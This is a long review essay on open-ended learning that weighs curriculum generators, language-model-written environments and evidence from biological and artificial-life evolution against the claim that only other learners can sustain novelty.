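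Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three networks reach an equilibrium, and the builder and the second agent coordinate well enough, no policy has a smaller maximum regret than the learner's. If success and failure are also clearly distinct, and some policy can succeed in every solvable environment, the learner will too. That would be good for a developer, but it would leave the builder with no failures to exploit, and the theorem does not show that learning would continue past that point.

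PAIRED is poor evidence against the claim, because the builder is a learner with its own objective, and so is the second agent.

### Hard levels without a trained generator

Training the builder turned out to be unnecessary. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that train a builder had often struggled because the builder is hard to train. An alternative called prioritized level replay, which has no second agent, did better in practice. It generates levels at random, estimates the learner's regret on each, and trains the learner on the levels with the highest estimates. The learner already predicts its future reward as part of training, and the method looks for levels where results exceed those predictions.

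Random search finds fewer useful levels as the learner improves. If 1% of random levels are at the right difficulty, a batch of 5,000 contains about 50. If the share falls to one in 100,000, most batches contain none. Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, ACCEL, therefore also makes small random edits to levels that have already proved useful, on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. In the maze experiments, it begins with empty rooms and adds or removes a few blocks at a time. It tests the edited levels and keeps only those with high estimated regret.

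The mazes became more complex, although nothing in ACCEL rewards complexity. In tests on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those used in training, ACCEL's agent solved 53%, compared with 25% for the agent trained by replaying random levels. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. An agent that has learned this strategy has little more to gain from such mazes, so ACCEL would have to generate a different kind of world for the agent to keep learning.

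ACCEL also ran on POET's obstacle courses, where it trained a single network on one graphics processor and produced levels of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% as many simulated steps as POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues caution that POET's specialists may solve individual terrains that ACCEL's generalist can't. On a varied set of the hardest courses, ACCEL's agent succeeded only 12% of the time, though no other method tested exceeded 2%. Still, difficulty kept rising without a second agent or a population, which is stronger evidence against the premise than POET provides.

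### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues questioned whether these methods select for regret. One common estimate of regret is the learner's highest score so far on a level minus the score it predicts for itself. If the learner once scored 0.8 and predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. But a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings predicts its score badly. It may reach the goal every time, for a score of 1, and still predict 0.4. The estimate is then 0.6, so a level it has already mastered looks more useful than one it has not.

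The researchers checked two such estimates on 2,500 navigation levels, ranging from those the robot always failed to those it always solved. One estimate did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a level, and the other correlated only weakly. Much of the training time went to levels the robot could already solve.

They proposed a simpler score. If the learner solves a level in a share $p$ of its attempts, the level's learnability is

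$$p(1-p)$$

The first factor is how often the learner gets a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. The value is highest when $p$ is one half, as with the results of self-play games.

By default, the method generates 5,000 random levels, tests the learner on each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The learner trains for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and then the method generates a new batch.

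To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 new solvable levels, picked those on which each agent did worst, and tested the agent on them again. Sampling by learnability beat both random levels and the regret-based methods they tested, including ACCEL. In two of the four settings, they gave learnability sampling fewer training updates to make up for the time it spent testing levels. An idealised method that knew which levels were solvable and chose those the robot failed most often did about as well as learnability sampling, so regret was a sound guide and the problem was how the other methods estimated it.

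This generator hardly counts as a learning agent, because it draws every level from the same distribution and sorts the results by the same formula. The levels it selects change only because the learner changes. Its success depends on how many random levels are worth learning from, and Rutherford and colleagues warn that random generation may fail when the space of environments is vast. Their score also assumes that each attempt either succeeds or fails.

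One of their tests bears on whether other learners would have been enough. They trained four robots together, each of which had to reach its own goal without hitting the others. Although every robot was already training alongside three other learners, selecting the layouts by learnability still improved the results considerably. The regret-based methods did no better than random layouts in this test.

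### XLand, AdA and the role of co-players

DeepMind combined generated environments with other learners on a much larger scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Each task in its 3D simulator, XLand, consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple conditions on the current situation, such as "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow one". The researchers calculate that worlds of 9 by 9 tiles have more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts, and that there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

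The researchers kept adjusting the tasks to the agents' performance because training on a fixed distribution of these tasks did not work well enough. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which added new policies to play against. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had not encountered in training.

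XLand's tasks had two or three players, so this result can't show that generated worlds are enough on their own or that the co-players were necessary. Stooke and colleagues found that adapting the tasks, rather than drawing them uniformly, mattered a great deal. But a task in XLand includes its co-players, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the worlds and goals from that of the co-players. One could separate them by freezing the co-players while the worlds and goals kept changing, and then doing the reverse.

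The later agent AdA trained on a similar range of tasks and learned to adapt within a task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA and human players repeatedly attempted 30 new tasks written by people, and AdA improved about as quickly as the humans. The experiments list the number of players as a setting, and only the single-player runs are evidence about learning without other agents. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA's novelty levelled off after about a month.

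An agent may learn more from opponents and environments together than from either alone. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects opponent-environment pairs by estimated regret. He tested it in a laser tag game and in car racing. The example below uses invented numbers to show why the pairing matters.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
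| Opponent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

Opponent A has a higher average regret than opponent B, and track 2 has a higher average regret than track 1, but the learner has most to gain from racing opponent B on track 2. Samvelyan found cases like this in both games. A method that chose opponents and tracks separately would miss these cases.

### What the designers left out

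Each of these generators works within a space that people designed. The last column of the table gives an example of something each one could never produce.

| Method | Is the generator a learning agent? | Other learners in training | Outside its space |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Doubtful: random mutation and a filter | Up to 20, on separate terrains | A moving platform |
| Enhanced POET | Doubtful: random mutation and a filter | Up to 40, on separate terrains | A tunnel, since each point has one ground height |
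| PAIRED, in mazes | Yes | The builder and a second agent | A locked door |
| ACCEL, in mazes | Doubtful: random edits and a filter | None | A locked door |
| Sampling by learnability, with one robot | No | None | A staircase |
| XLand | Partly: new co-players are learners | One or two co-players | A goal that depends on earlier events |

Competing agents face the same restriction. The hide-and-seek agents ran out of uses for boxes and ramps, much as the original POET ran out of kinds of obstacle. A plateau in a generated world is therefore an argument for rivals only if rivals in the same world would have kept learning for longer. None of these experiments tested that, so they leave the weak form of the claim open. They also don't refute the strong form, because every run was finite and the longest-lasting process, Enhanced POET, had a population of learners.

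By 2026, researchers were applying the same ideas to environments for language models that use tools and software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) surveys this work and distinguishes between making tasks harder as the agent improves and widening the range of environments, sometimes by adding new structures. ACCEL and sampling by learnability do only the first. Enhanced POET widened the range somewhat when its landscape networks grew new parts, but its designers had decided in advance that every environment would be a landscape.

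Li and colleagues also report that there are established ways to check whether a generated environment works correctly, but far less research on measuring its diversity or complexity. A developer can confirm that a thousand new environments run without errors but not know whether agents would learn anything different from them than from the last thousand. Enhanced POET's count was one answer to that problem, but it requires testing each new environment on every agent so far, which takes more computation the longer a run lasts.

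## Environments written by language models

A generator like POET can only rearrange the parts its designers gave it, so its obstacle courses could never include a moving platform. A language model that writes programs has no fixed list of parts, so in principle it could write any environment a computer can run, including the rules for what earns a reward. It can also propose an idea for an environment and judge whether it is worth training on.

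### OMNI-EPIC

An early system of this kind comes from Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*. Language models wrote tasks for a simulated robot that could drive, turn and jump. The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions written by the researchers, and then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and finds the tasks most like it, including ones the robot failed. A language model reads these and describes a new task in words.
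2. A language model turns the description into Python code that sets up the world, moves its objects, gives rewards and ends the attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. A language model compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. A network that has already solved a similar task trains on the new one by reinforcement learning.
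5. A separate piece of generated code checks whether the robot succeeded. If it failed, the model can make the task easier. A task that still defeats the robot after several revisions enters the archive as a failure.

The third step exists because a robot could learn endless tasks nobody would care about, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Researchers had tried to define "interesting" with a formula, but systems that optimised for the formula found ways to satisfy it without doing anything interesting. *OMNI* (2023), an earlier version of the method, instead relies on the sense of what is interesting that language models have learned from human writing.

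In one of five short runs, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After the robot had crossed one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the language model wrote a task that combined the two. After the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks.

A longer run of 200 cycles produced tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers, although nothing moved in the three starting tasks. For this run, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that the robot solved every task. The run therefore shows how varied the model's tasks were, but not whether a learner could have mastered them as they were generated.

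When the robot did train, the measure of progress was adapted from Enhanced POET's count of new environments created and solved. For a task to count, a language model also had to rate it as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The count rose until the budget for running the system ran out. But language models decided what was interesting both during the run and in the count, so the count could miss repetition that language models tend to overlook.

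### Simulated worlds without code

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see next from what it has seen and done so far. DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, creates a world from a text prompt and renders it at 24 frames per second as an agent moves through it. The abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a NeurIPS talk, describes such models as a way to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

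*SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes a first attempt at such training. SIMA 2 is an agent built on Gemini, Google's language model, that sees a screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing video games. To let it improve without more recordings, the researchers had one Gemini model set tasks and another score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.

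The first experiment used ASKA, a survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. In a second experiment, the task setter chose what to practise and concentrated on weak skills, such as using the crafting menu. The resulting agent got much further through the game than the original.

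SIMA 2 practised tasks in Genie 3 city scenes, such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, which took place in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

The agent therefore improved without a rival in the simulation. Google said that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates the results of the agent's actions, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. The Decoder reported that Genie 3 also could not reliably simulate several agents at once. But the experiment used a limited set of worlds and mostly tested navigation. It shows that skills can transfer from one kind of generated world to another, but not how long the improvement would last.

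In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026, *Genie 4*) announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics. Google acknowledges that its objects and visual details can drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). Drift matters for training because an agent can't learn to find its way back to a tower that has disappeared. Code avoids this problem because a program can store the tower's position.

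### Environment Duels

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write environments for one another. Nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several smaller ones, each wrote ten text games in Python. A player reads descriptions, types commands and has 24 actions to win. In one game, the player has to find the fault in a cooling system with a limited number of tests and repair kits.

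Each author also wrote a hint that explained the key idea without giving the answer. The goal was a game that capable players would lose without the hint and win with it. A game that is hard only because it is broken or unfair would fail this test, since a hint about strategy would not help.

All nine models played every game from four starting positions, with and without the hint. Each author then saw how the others had played, including three pairs of full attempts, and could revise its game and hint once. The models played everything again, which makes

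$$90 \times 9 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 12{,}960$$

episodes. If $p^0$ is the share of games that players win without the hint and $p^h$ the share they win with it, the "hint lift" is $p^h - p^0$.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Won without the hint | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Won with the hint | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Hint lift | 6.3 points | 13.4 points |

The revision made the games harder but no less fair, since players with the hint did as well as before. Players still won more than three-quarters of games without help, so most games fell well short of the authors' goal. One revision also can't show whether the games would have kept getting harder.

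Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol won the most games, but three smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the hardest games. Those three wrote nine of the ten games that Claude Opus 5 lost at least once. Jin and colleagues suggest that training may explain this, since DeepSeek's developers report using automatically built environments extensively.

Hints from the strongest players could do harm, turning 17.7% of the weakest players' wins into losses, compared with at most 7.7% for other authors' hints. Weaker authors tended to name the trap and the right move, while the strongest described the mechanism and left the player to work out what to do. Weak players given such a hint committed too early. An author that keeps improving may therefore become worse at teaching a learner that has fallen behind.

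Jin and colleagues also report that the strongest players revised their games least, but across all nine models they found no significant relationship between playing strength and the effect of revision. GPT-5.6 Sol's games hardly changed, while Qwen3.8-27B's revisions lowered the share of wins without the hint by 13.1 percentage points.

The nine language models wrote games with overlapping ideas. Eight of them used rules that depend on whether a number is odd or even, or on a similar logical operation, in a total of 14 games. Two models each wrote a game about a faulty cooling system with unreliable instruments, titled *Bay 12 Coolant Loop* and *Coolant Bay 7*. Jin and colleagues conclude that a population of model authors explores a narrower range of ideas than its size suggests. Some of the similarity may come from the shared instructions, which suggest building a trap around "a non-obvious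 invariant". The instructions don't mention odd and even numbers, but parity is a standard example of such an invariant.

### What a model learned from the games

Jin and colleagues then tested whether training on such games makes a model better at other tasks. Four authors each wrote 200 more games. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each set, without hints, and tested the copies on five collections of problems in mathematics, coding, reasoning and tool use.

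| Author of the training games | Hint lift for Qwen3.8-27B before training | Average gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B itself | 10.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest games of the nine models, yet training on them produced almost no gain. Difficulty alone therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much a learner will gain. Jin and colleagues argue that hint lift is a better guide, because average gains follow the same order as hint lift.

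The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one learner and four authors, and each hint lift is measured on about 40 pairs of plays, so the highest and lowest differ by roughly five games. The gains are also small, and there was no comparison with games written by people.

Qwen3.8-27B gained more from training on games written by GPT-5.6 Sol than on its own games, but it gained less from games written by the other two models. Training on another model's games was therefore not always better.

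The games were cheap to design, which is relevant to the premise that environments can't be built fast enough. Designing all 90 cost about $822 in computing, or roughly $9 each, whereas Barber and Denain's interviewees put a typical training task at $200 to $2,000. The comparison is loose because a short text game is simpler than many of the tasks developers buy. Still, the difference suggests that the limit is shifting from the cost of writing environments to their quality and variety.

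### Aiming environments at the learner

A developer can also use a language model to alter existing environments. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of code between the learner and an environment built by people. The layer can change the starting situation, restrict what the learner may see or do, or join two tasks together. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the layer can first hide the mug in a drawer. The original program still checks whether the learner has succeeded, so the language model doesn't have to write a reliable check.

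A language model chooses the changes. It examines the learner's attempts at a task, identifies a weakness, writes a change that targets it, and tests the result on new attempts. It makes the task harder if the learner always succeeds and easier if the learner struggles. In the main experiments, the learner was the same language model, so it was not copying a stronger teacher.

Huang and colleagues compared three sources of practice in fixing bugs in real software. Each supplied 300 environments. The learner improved by collecting written advice from its attempts, while its parameters stayed fixed.

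| Source of practice | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 47.67% |
| Generated environments, not aimed at the learner | 50.37% |
| Original environments | 52.13% |
| Environments aimed at the learner's weaknesses | 54.79% |

Results with the targeted environments were still rising at 300 environments, while the other two had flattened. This favours adaptation over adding more environments. However, the methods were matched only on the number of environments. Diagnosing weaknesses and testing changes required extra attempts, which used computing power that the other methods could have used for something else. The lead over the original environments, about 2.7 points, is also no larger than the standard deviation of the results in the paper's main test on the same kind of problem.

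The difference was larger in *SimWorld Studio* (2026), where a coding agent called SimCoder builds realistic 3D scenes, such as streets and mazes, for another agent to navigate. The navigating agent wrote itself rules based on its failures, such as to turn around first if the goal is behind it. Once the navigating agent succeeded often enough, SimCoder moved on to scenes with longer routes and more obstacles. On a separate navigation test, the trained agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent that practised at a fixed difficulty and 50% for an untrained one.

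This was a limited form of what the paper calls co-evolution. The researchers defined eight difficulty levels in advance, and the learner's success rate determined only when to move up. Raising the difficulty on a preset schedule instead would show how much of the 18-point gain came from responding to the learner and how much from the harder scenes.

Variety also helped without any targeting. In another of the paper's experiments, agents practiced for a fixed total of 200 episodes, spread over 1 to 30 scenes. Using more scenes raised the largest model's success rate by 5.5 points.

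### Whether a frozen author counts against the claim

While the learner practised, none of these systems trained the language model that wrote the environments. If learning means changing parameters, their success therefore counts against the strong form of the claim.

A defender can reply that some of the systems that wrote these environments did learn in another sense. SimCoder writes new tools when a problem keeps recurring and uses them in later scenes. OMNI-EPIC's archive changes what its model proposes next. If collecting written rules counts as learning for the navigating agent, collecting tools should count as learning for SimCoder.

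The training study in *Environment Duels* avoids this difficulty because the authors had finished all their games before the learner began. Qwen3.8-27B still improved, so environments can be useful even if their author does not keep adapting. But the model trained only once on each set of 200 games and gained at most two points on average, and the games may not keep helping over longer training.

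### Whether the novelty comes from people

A second defence is that the language models' ideas came from people. The models learned about bridges, levers and cooling systems from text written by people, who are learning agents. On this view, a frozen model passes on novelty that earlier learners produced. *OMNI* explicitly depends on this, since it takes its sense of what is interesting from human writing. Faldor and colleagues can't rule out that their system's environments resemble ones in the model's training data, though they searched online and did not find the same ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that removing people from training does not remove the goals, data and tools they contributed to it.

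The similarity of the games in *Environment Duels* fits this view, because models that draw on the same human puzzles should often pick the same ones. The similarity doesn't prove it, since the models shared instructions and may have trained on one another's output.

Even if the ideas do come from people, this defence changes the claim. Leibo and colleagues' argument relies on agents that respond to the learner, and existing text doesn't change in response to what the learner does. If a fixed record of human ideas could keep a learner improving, other learners would need to have existed, but none would need to be learning now, so a developer could train a single agent without rivals.

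The defence must also distinguish a programmer who writes one rule for placing walls from a library that describes thousands of games. Otherwise, every source with a human author would count. One reasonable test is whether the supply of new environments depends on how much human text their author has learned from.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing four authors:

| | Author stays frozen | Author keeps training on the learner's results |
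|---|---|---|
| **Trained on human text** | A | B |
| **Trained only on computer-generated programs** | C | D |

The learner should be a robot controller trained from scratch, so that human text can reach it only through the environments. All four authors would write in a simple programming language in which every program runs, because otherwise C and D might fail just because of syntax errors. Each author would have the same total computing power, and the same filter would select environments of suitable difficulty. Researchers could measure novelty with Enhanced POET's rankings of agents to avoid relying on a language model's opinion. When a learner stopped improving, they would also have to check for loss of plasticity.

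If A and B kept the learner improving but C and D did not, human text would be the important ingredient, and A's success would show that the author does not need to keep learning. If only B and D kept the learner improving, that would support the claim that the source must be a learner. If C kept the learner improving, neither defence would work, because C neither learns during the run nor draws on human text.

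A finite run could show only which authors lasted longer, so the researchers should repeat it with different amounts of text. If A ran out ten times sooner with a tenth of the text, it would probably be using up a store of human ideas. If the amount of text made little difference, A would more likely be producing new ideas by combining old ones with what it observed about the learner.

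## Evidence from biological evolution and artificial life

The case for other learners draws much of its support from nature. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute continuing innovation there to interactions between organisms, such as arms races between predators and prey. If such interactions keep evolution going, the fossil record should show their influence, and evolution should gradually stop where they are absent. Biologists have looked for this influence in fossils and have tried to minimise it by growing bacteria in flasks.

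### The Red Queen and the Court Jester

*Running with the Red Queen* explains Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which gave the Core War experiment Digital Red Queen its name. According to the hypothesis, whenever one species adapts, the species that interact with it adapt in response, so all of them must keep evolving to survive, even if the physical world stays the same. Biologists had previously expected evolution to slow to a halt once a species was well adapted to its physical surroundings, and to resume only when those surroundings changed. The Red Queen hypothesis instead predicts that species keep changing endlessly, but that their average relative fitness stays constant because their rivals improve too.

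The competing Court Jester hypothesis holds that physical changes, such as shifts in climate and landscape, dominate evolution on a large scale. Climate is not a learning agent, so this hypothesis challenges the inference from nature that only other learners supply novelty.

To compare the effects of competition and climate, researchers estimate how often new species form and how often species die out, using fossils or, as *Clade diversification dynamics and the biotic and abiotic controls of speciation* describes, evolutionary family trees. If competition between species is important, new species should form less often as a group becomes crowded. If climate is important, the rates should follow variables such as temperature or sea level.

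Neither hypothesis explains everything. *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers* covers 250 million years of crocodiles and their extinct relatives. It finds that neither kind of driver dominated and that how the two combined depended on the animals' ecology. Earlier studies found similar patterns in sharks and foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells). *Late Cretaceous ammonoids show that drivers of diversification are regionally heterogeneous* reports that the causes of diversification in ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, differed from region to region.

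According to *The Evolutionary Ecology of Biotic Association in a Megadiverse Bivalve Superfamily*, interactions between species are most evident on land, where insects and flowering plants have shaped each other's evolution. They may seem less important in the sea partly because biologists know so little about how most marine groups interact. Newer research has found effects of interactions between species over more than 40 million years. Researchers once thought that timescale separated the Red Queen and Court Jester hypotheses, with the Red Queen acting over geologically short periods and the Court Jester over much longer ones.

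This evidence counts against the idea that other organisms alone keep evolution going. It doesn't show that physical change would have been enough on its own, because every fossil species lived among competitors. Species counts are also an indirect measure of novelty, since a lineage can split into many similar species or acquire a new ability without splitting.

### Bacteria in a constant world

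An experiment can hold the physical world constant. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh liquid every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ generations, until the glucose runs out. The populations have now passed 75,000 generations.

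The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, so they can make bacteria compete against their own ancestors. They define fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates. If the bacteria were running out of ways to adapt, their fitness should approach a ceiling. Michael Wiser and colleagues tested this in 2013 by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits as

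$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

where $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor and $t$ is the number of generations. The first curve can never exceed 1.7007. The second is a power law, which keeps slowing but has no upper limit. Once $t$ is large, fitness increases by about 24% each time the number of generations grows tenfold, since $10^{0.095} \approx 1.24$.

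The power law fitted the data much better. When Wiser and colleagues used only the early generations to predict the later ones, the power law was accurate, but the curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated improvement. Even when extended over millions of generations, the power law gives growth rates that some bacteria already reach in ideal conditions, so it isn't physically absurd.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data. In more than 1,100 competitions, they measured nine of the populations against a strain from generation 40,000. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling. All nine populations improved. There could still be a ceiling far above the fitness they have reached, but there was no sign of one in 60,000 generations.

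### Why both sides can cite the bacteria

Lenski designed the experiment to limit interactions between the bacteria. A single limiting sugar left few ways to specialise, and low cell density kept waste products scarce. Interactions still evolved in most of the populations. According to *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, researchers discovered one case by accident when they noticed that a population formed both large and small colonies.

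Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, explained how two types of bacteria can coexist on one sugar. Bacteria that grow fastest on glucose excrete acetate but are slow to start consuming it once the glucose is gone. This leaves food for a type that grows more slowly but switches to acetate sooner. The coexistence lasted more than 14,000 generations. When other researchers isolated one of the two types and let it evolve alone, it split into two types again.

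For *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from all 12 populations every 500 generations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* summarises their finding that, in some populations, separate groups coexisted for over 10,000 generations while each continued to acquire its own mutations. Under simple competition, one group would normally have replaced the other much sooner, so the groups were probably exploiting different opportunities.

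A critic of the claim can therefore say that evolution continued for decades in a constant environment. A defender can reply that the environment was constant only from the researchers' point of view. Each bacterium's environment included hundreds of millions of other bacteria that were also evolving and that turned glucose into a new source of food.

Two findings favour the critic. Lenski reports that the interactions usually had small effects compared with the overall gains in fitness. Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from a model in which beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different beneficial mutations compete to take over the population. The model doesn't require the bacteria to create new opportunities for one another.

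The defender can answer that higher fitness is not the same as novelty, because growing steadily better on glucose is like running the same maze a little faster. The most striking new ability appeared in only one population, which began to consume citrate after about 31,000 generations. Citrate had been in the liquid from the start because it helps the bacteria absorb iron. But the mutation that let them feed on it was useful partly because their lineage had already become better at using acetate, which the bacteria produce. The new ability depended on both the fixed ingredients and the bacteria's effect on their surroundings.

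Comparing later gains in populations that did and did not split into interacting groups would help distinguish between these explanations. In a simulation, researchers can also remove the interactions they want to test. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, Wiser (2015) found that fitness followed the same kind of power law in both the simplest and the most complex environments.

### Parasites in Tierra and Avida

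Avida's best-known predecessor is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its organisms are programs that copy themselves within a shared computer memory. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced parasites about half as long, which had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved to use the parasites' processor time. Ray had not programmed any of these strategies, but new ones eventually stopped appearing.

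*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used Avida to measure how parasites affect the evolution of complex traits. A host gets resources by performing at least one of nine logic functions. A function's complexity is the smallest number of NAND operations needed to perform it, since NAND is the only logic operation built into the programs' language. NOT needs one, and EQU, which tests whether two inputs are equal, needs five. Hosts earn nothing extra for harder functions. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same functions, and it then takes 80% of the host's processor time.

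All hosts began with NOT. The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, then varied the parasites' role.

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | Rose slowly; no population evolved EQU |
| Co-evolving with the hosts | Rose the most; 17 of 50 populations evolved EQU |
| Removed halfway | Between the results above |
| Frozen in their halfway state | Between the results above |
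| Replayed from an earlier run | Between the results above |
| One host against one parasite at a time | No higher than without parasites |

Parasites drove complexity up because they kept a kind of memory of the functions hosts had abandoned. Individual parasites came to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. A host that returned to an abandoned function would meet parasites that could still exploit it, so it usually had to evolve a new and harder one. With only one host and one parasite at a time, this memory gave the parasites little or no advantage, and the effect disappeared. AlphaStar's league preserved old opponents for a similar reason.

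The experiments with frozen and replayed parasites test whether a source of novelty has to adapt. Frozen parasites were varied but did not change. Replayed parasites changed over time, but they followed the course of an earlier run regardless of what the current hosts did. Both produced more complex hosts than no parasites did, but less complex hosts than parasites that responded to the hosts. The replay result is less certain because the parasites died out in 30 populations, compared with 12 in the original runs, which left those hosts with nothing to escape. Frozen parasites died out in only 3 of 49 populations, so extinction is a less likely explanation for their weaker effect.

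This is good evidence that adaptive rivals can do better than fixed ones, but it doesn't show that rivals are necessary. In an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when the researchers rewarded the other eight functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. Co-evolution with parasites had the advantage that nobody had to write a reward scheme, but the hand-written scheme did at least as well on this measure, although the set-ups were not identical.

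Co-evolution also reached a limit. Zaman and colleagues started another set of runs with hosts that could already perform EQU. Average complexity fell at first, then settled at about the same level as in the runs that began with NOT. The parasites kept the hosts more complex than they would have been without them, but there were only nine functions to evolve.

### Testing whether novelty continues

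Counting functions works in Avida because its designers defined them in advance. For systems in which nobody knows what will evolve, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed evolutionary activity statistics in the 1990s. Researchers choose a kind of component to track, such as genotypes, and give each one a counter. In a simple version, the activity of component $i$ at time $t$ is

$$a_i(t) = \sum_{s=0}^{t} \Delta_i(s)$$

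where $\Delta_i(s)$ is 1 if the component exists at time $s$ and 0 if it does not. Useful components tend to persist, so their counters climb, but a useless component can also persist by luck. The researchers therefore run a "shadow" version in which births, deaths and mutations occur at the same rates but chance decides which organisms reproduce. If hardly any component in the shadow version reaches a count of 200, one that passes 200 in the real system has probably survived because it was useful. Adaptive novelty continues as long as new components keep crossing the threshold.

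Bedau and colleagues applied this test and found unbounded activity in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. Alastair Channon later reported that Geb, a simulated world of competing creatures, also passed. However, the test's result depends on which components researchers choose to count. *TerraLingua* (2026) objects that an open-ended system may produce a kind of novelty that nobody thought to measure. A long series of slightly different genotypes could also pass the test without any organism gaining a new ability.

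### A society of language models

*TerraLingua* argues that classical artificial-life systems often stalled because their worlds gave organisms too little to build on. Its own simulation adds written language. Twenty agents, each controlled by the same 32-billion-parameter language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They must find food, they live for at most 100 steps, and they can spend energy to produce offspring, which inherit slightly altered personality traits. They can also leave written notes, which the paper calls artifacts, for others to read, edit or destroy. The model's parameters never change, so anything that accumulates must do so in the notes.

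The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| Version | Average survival, in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, readable notes | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
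| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

In the standard version, agents built on one another's notes. One series of notes began with records of first encounters and grew into a formal protocol for sharing energy. In another run, some agents ordered others to report to a central location, and others responded with manifestos for independence. When agents couldn't read notes, their populations survived longest, but chains of notes that built on earlier ones stayed short. Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out.

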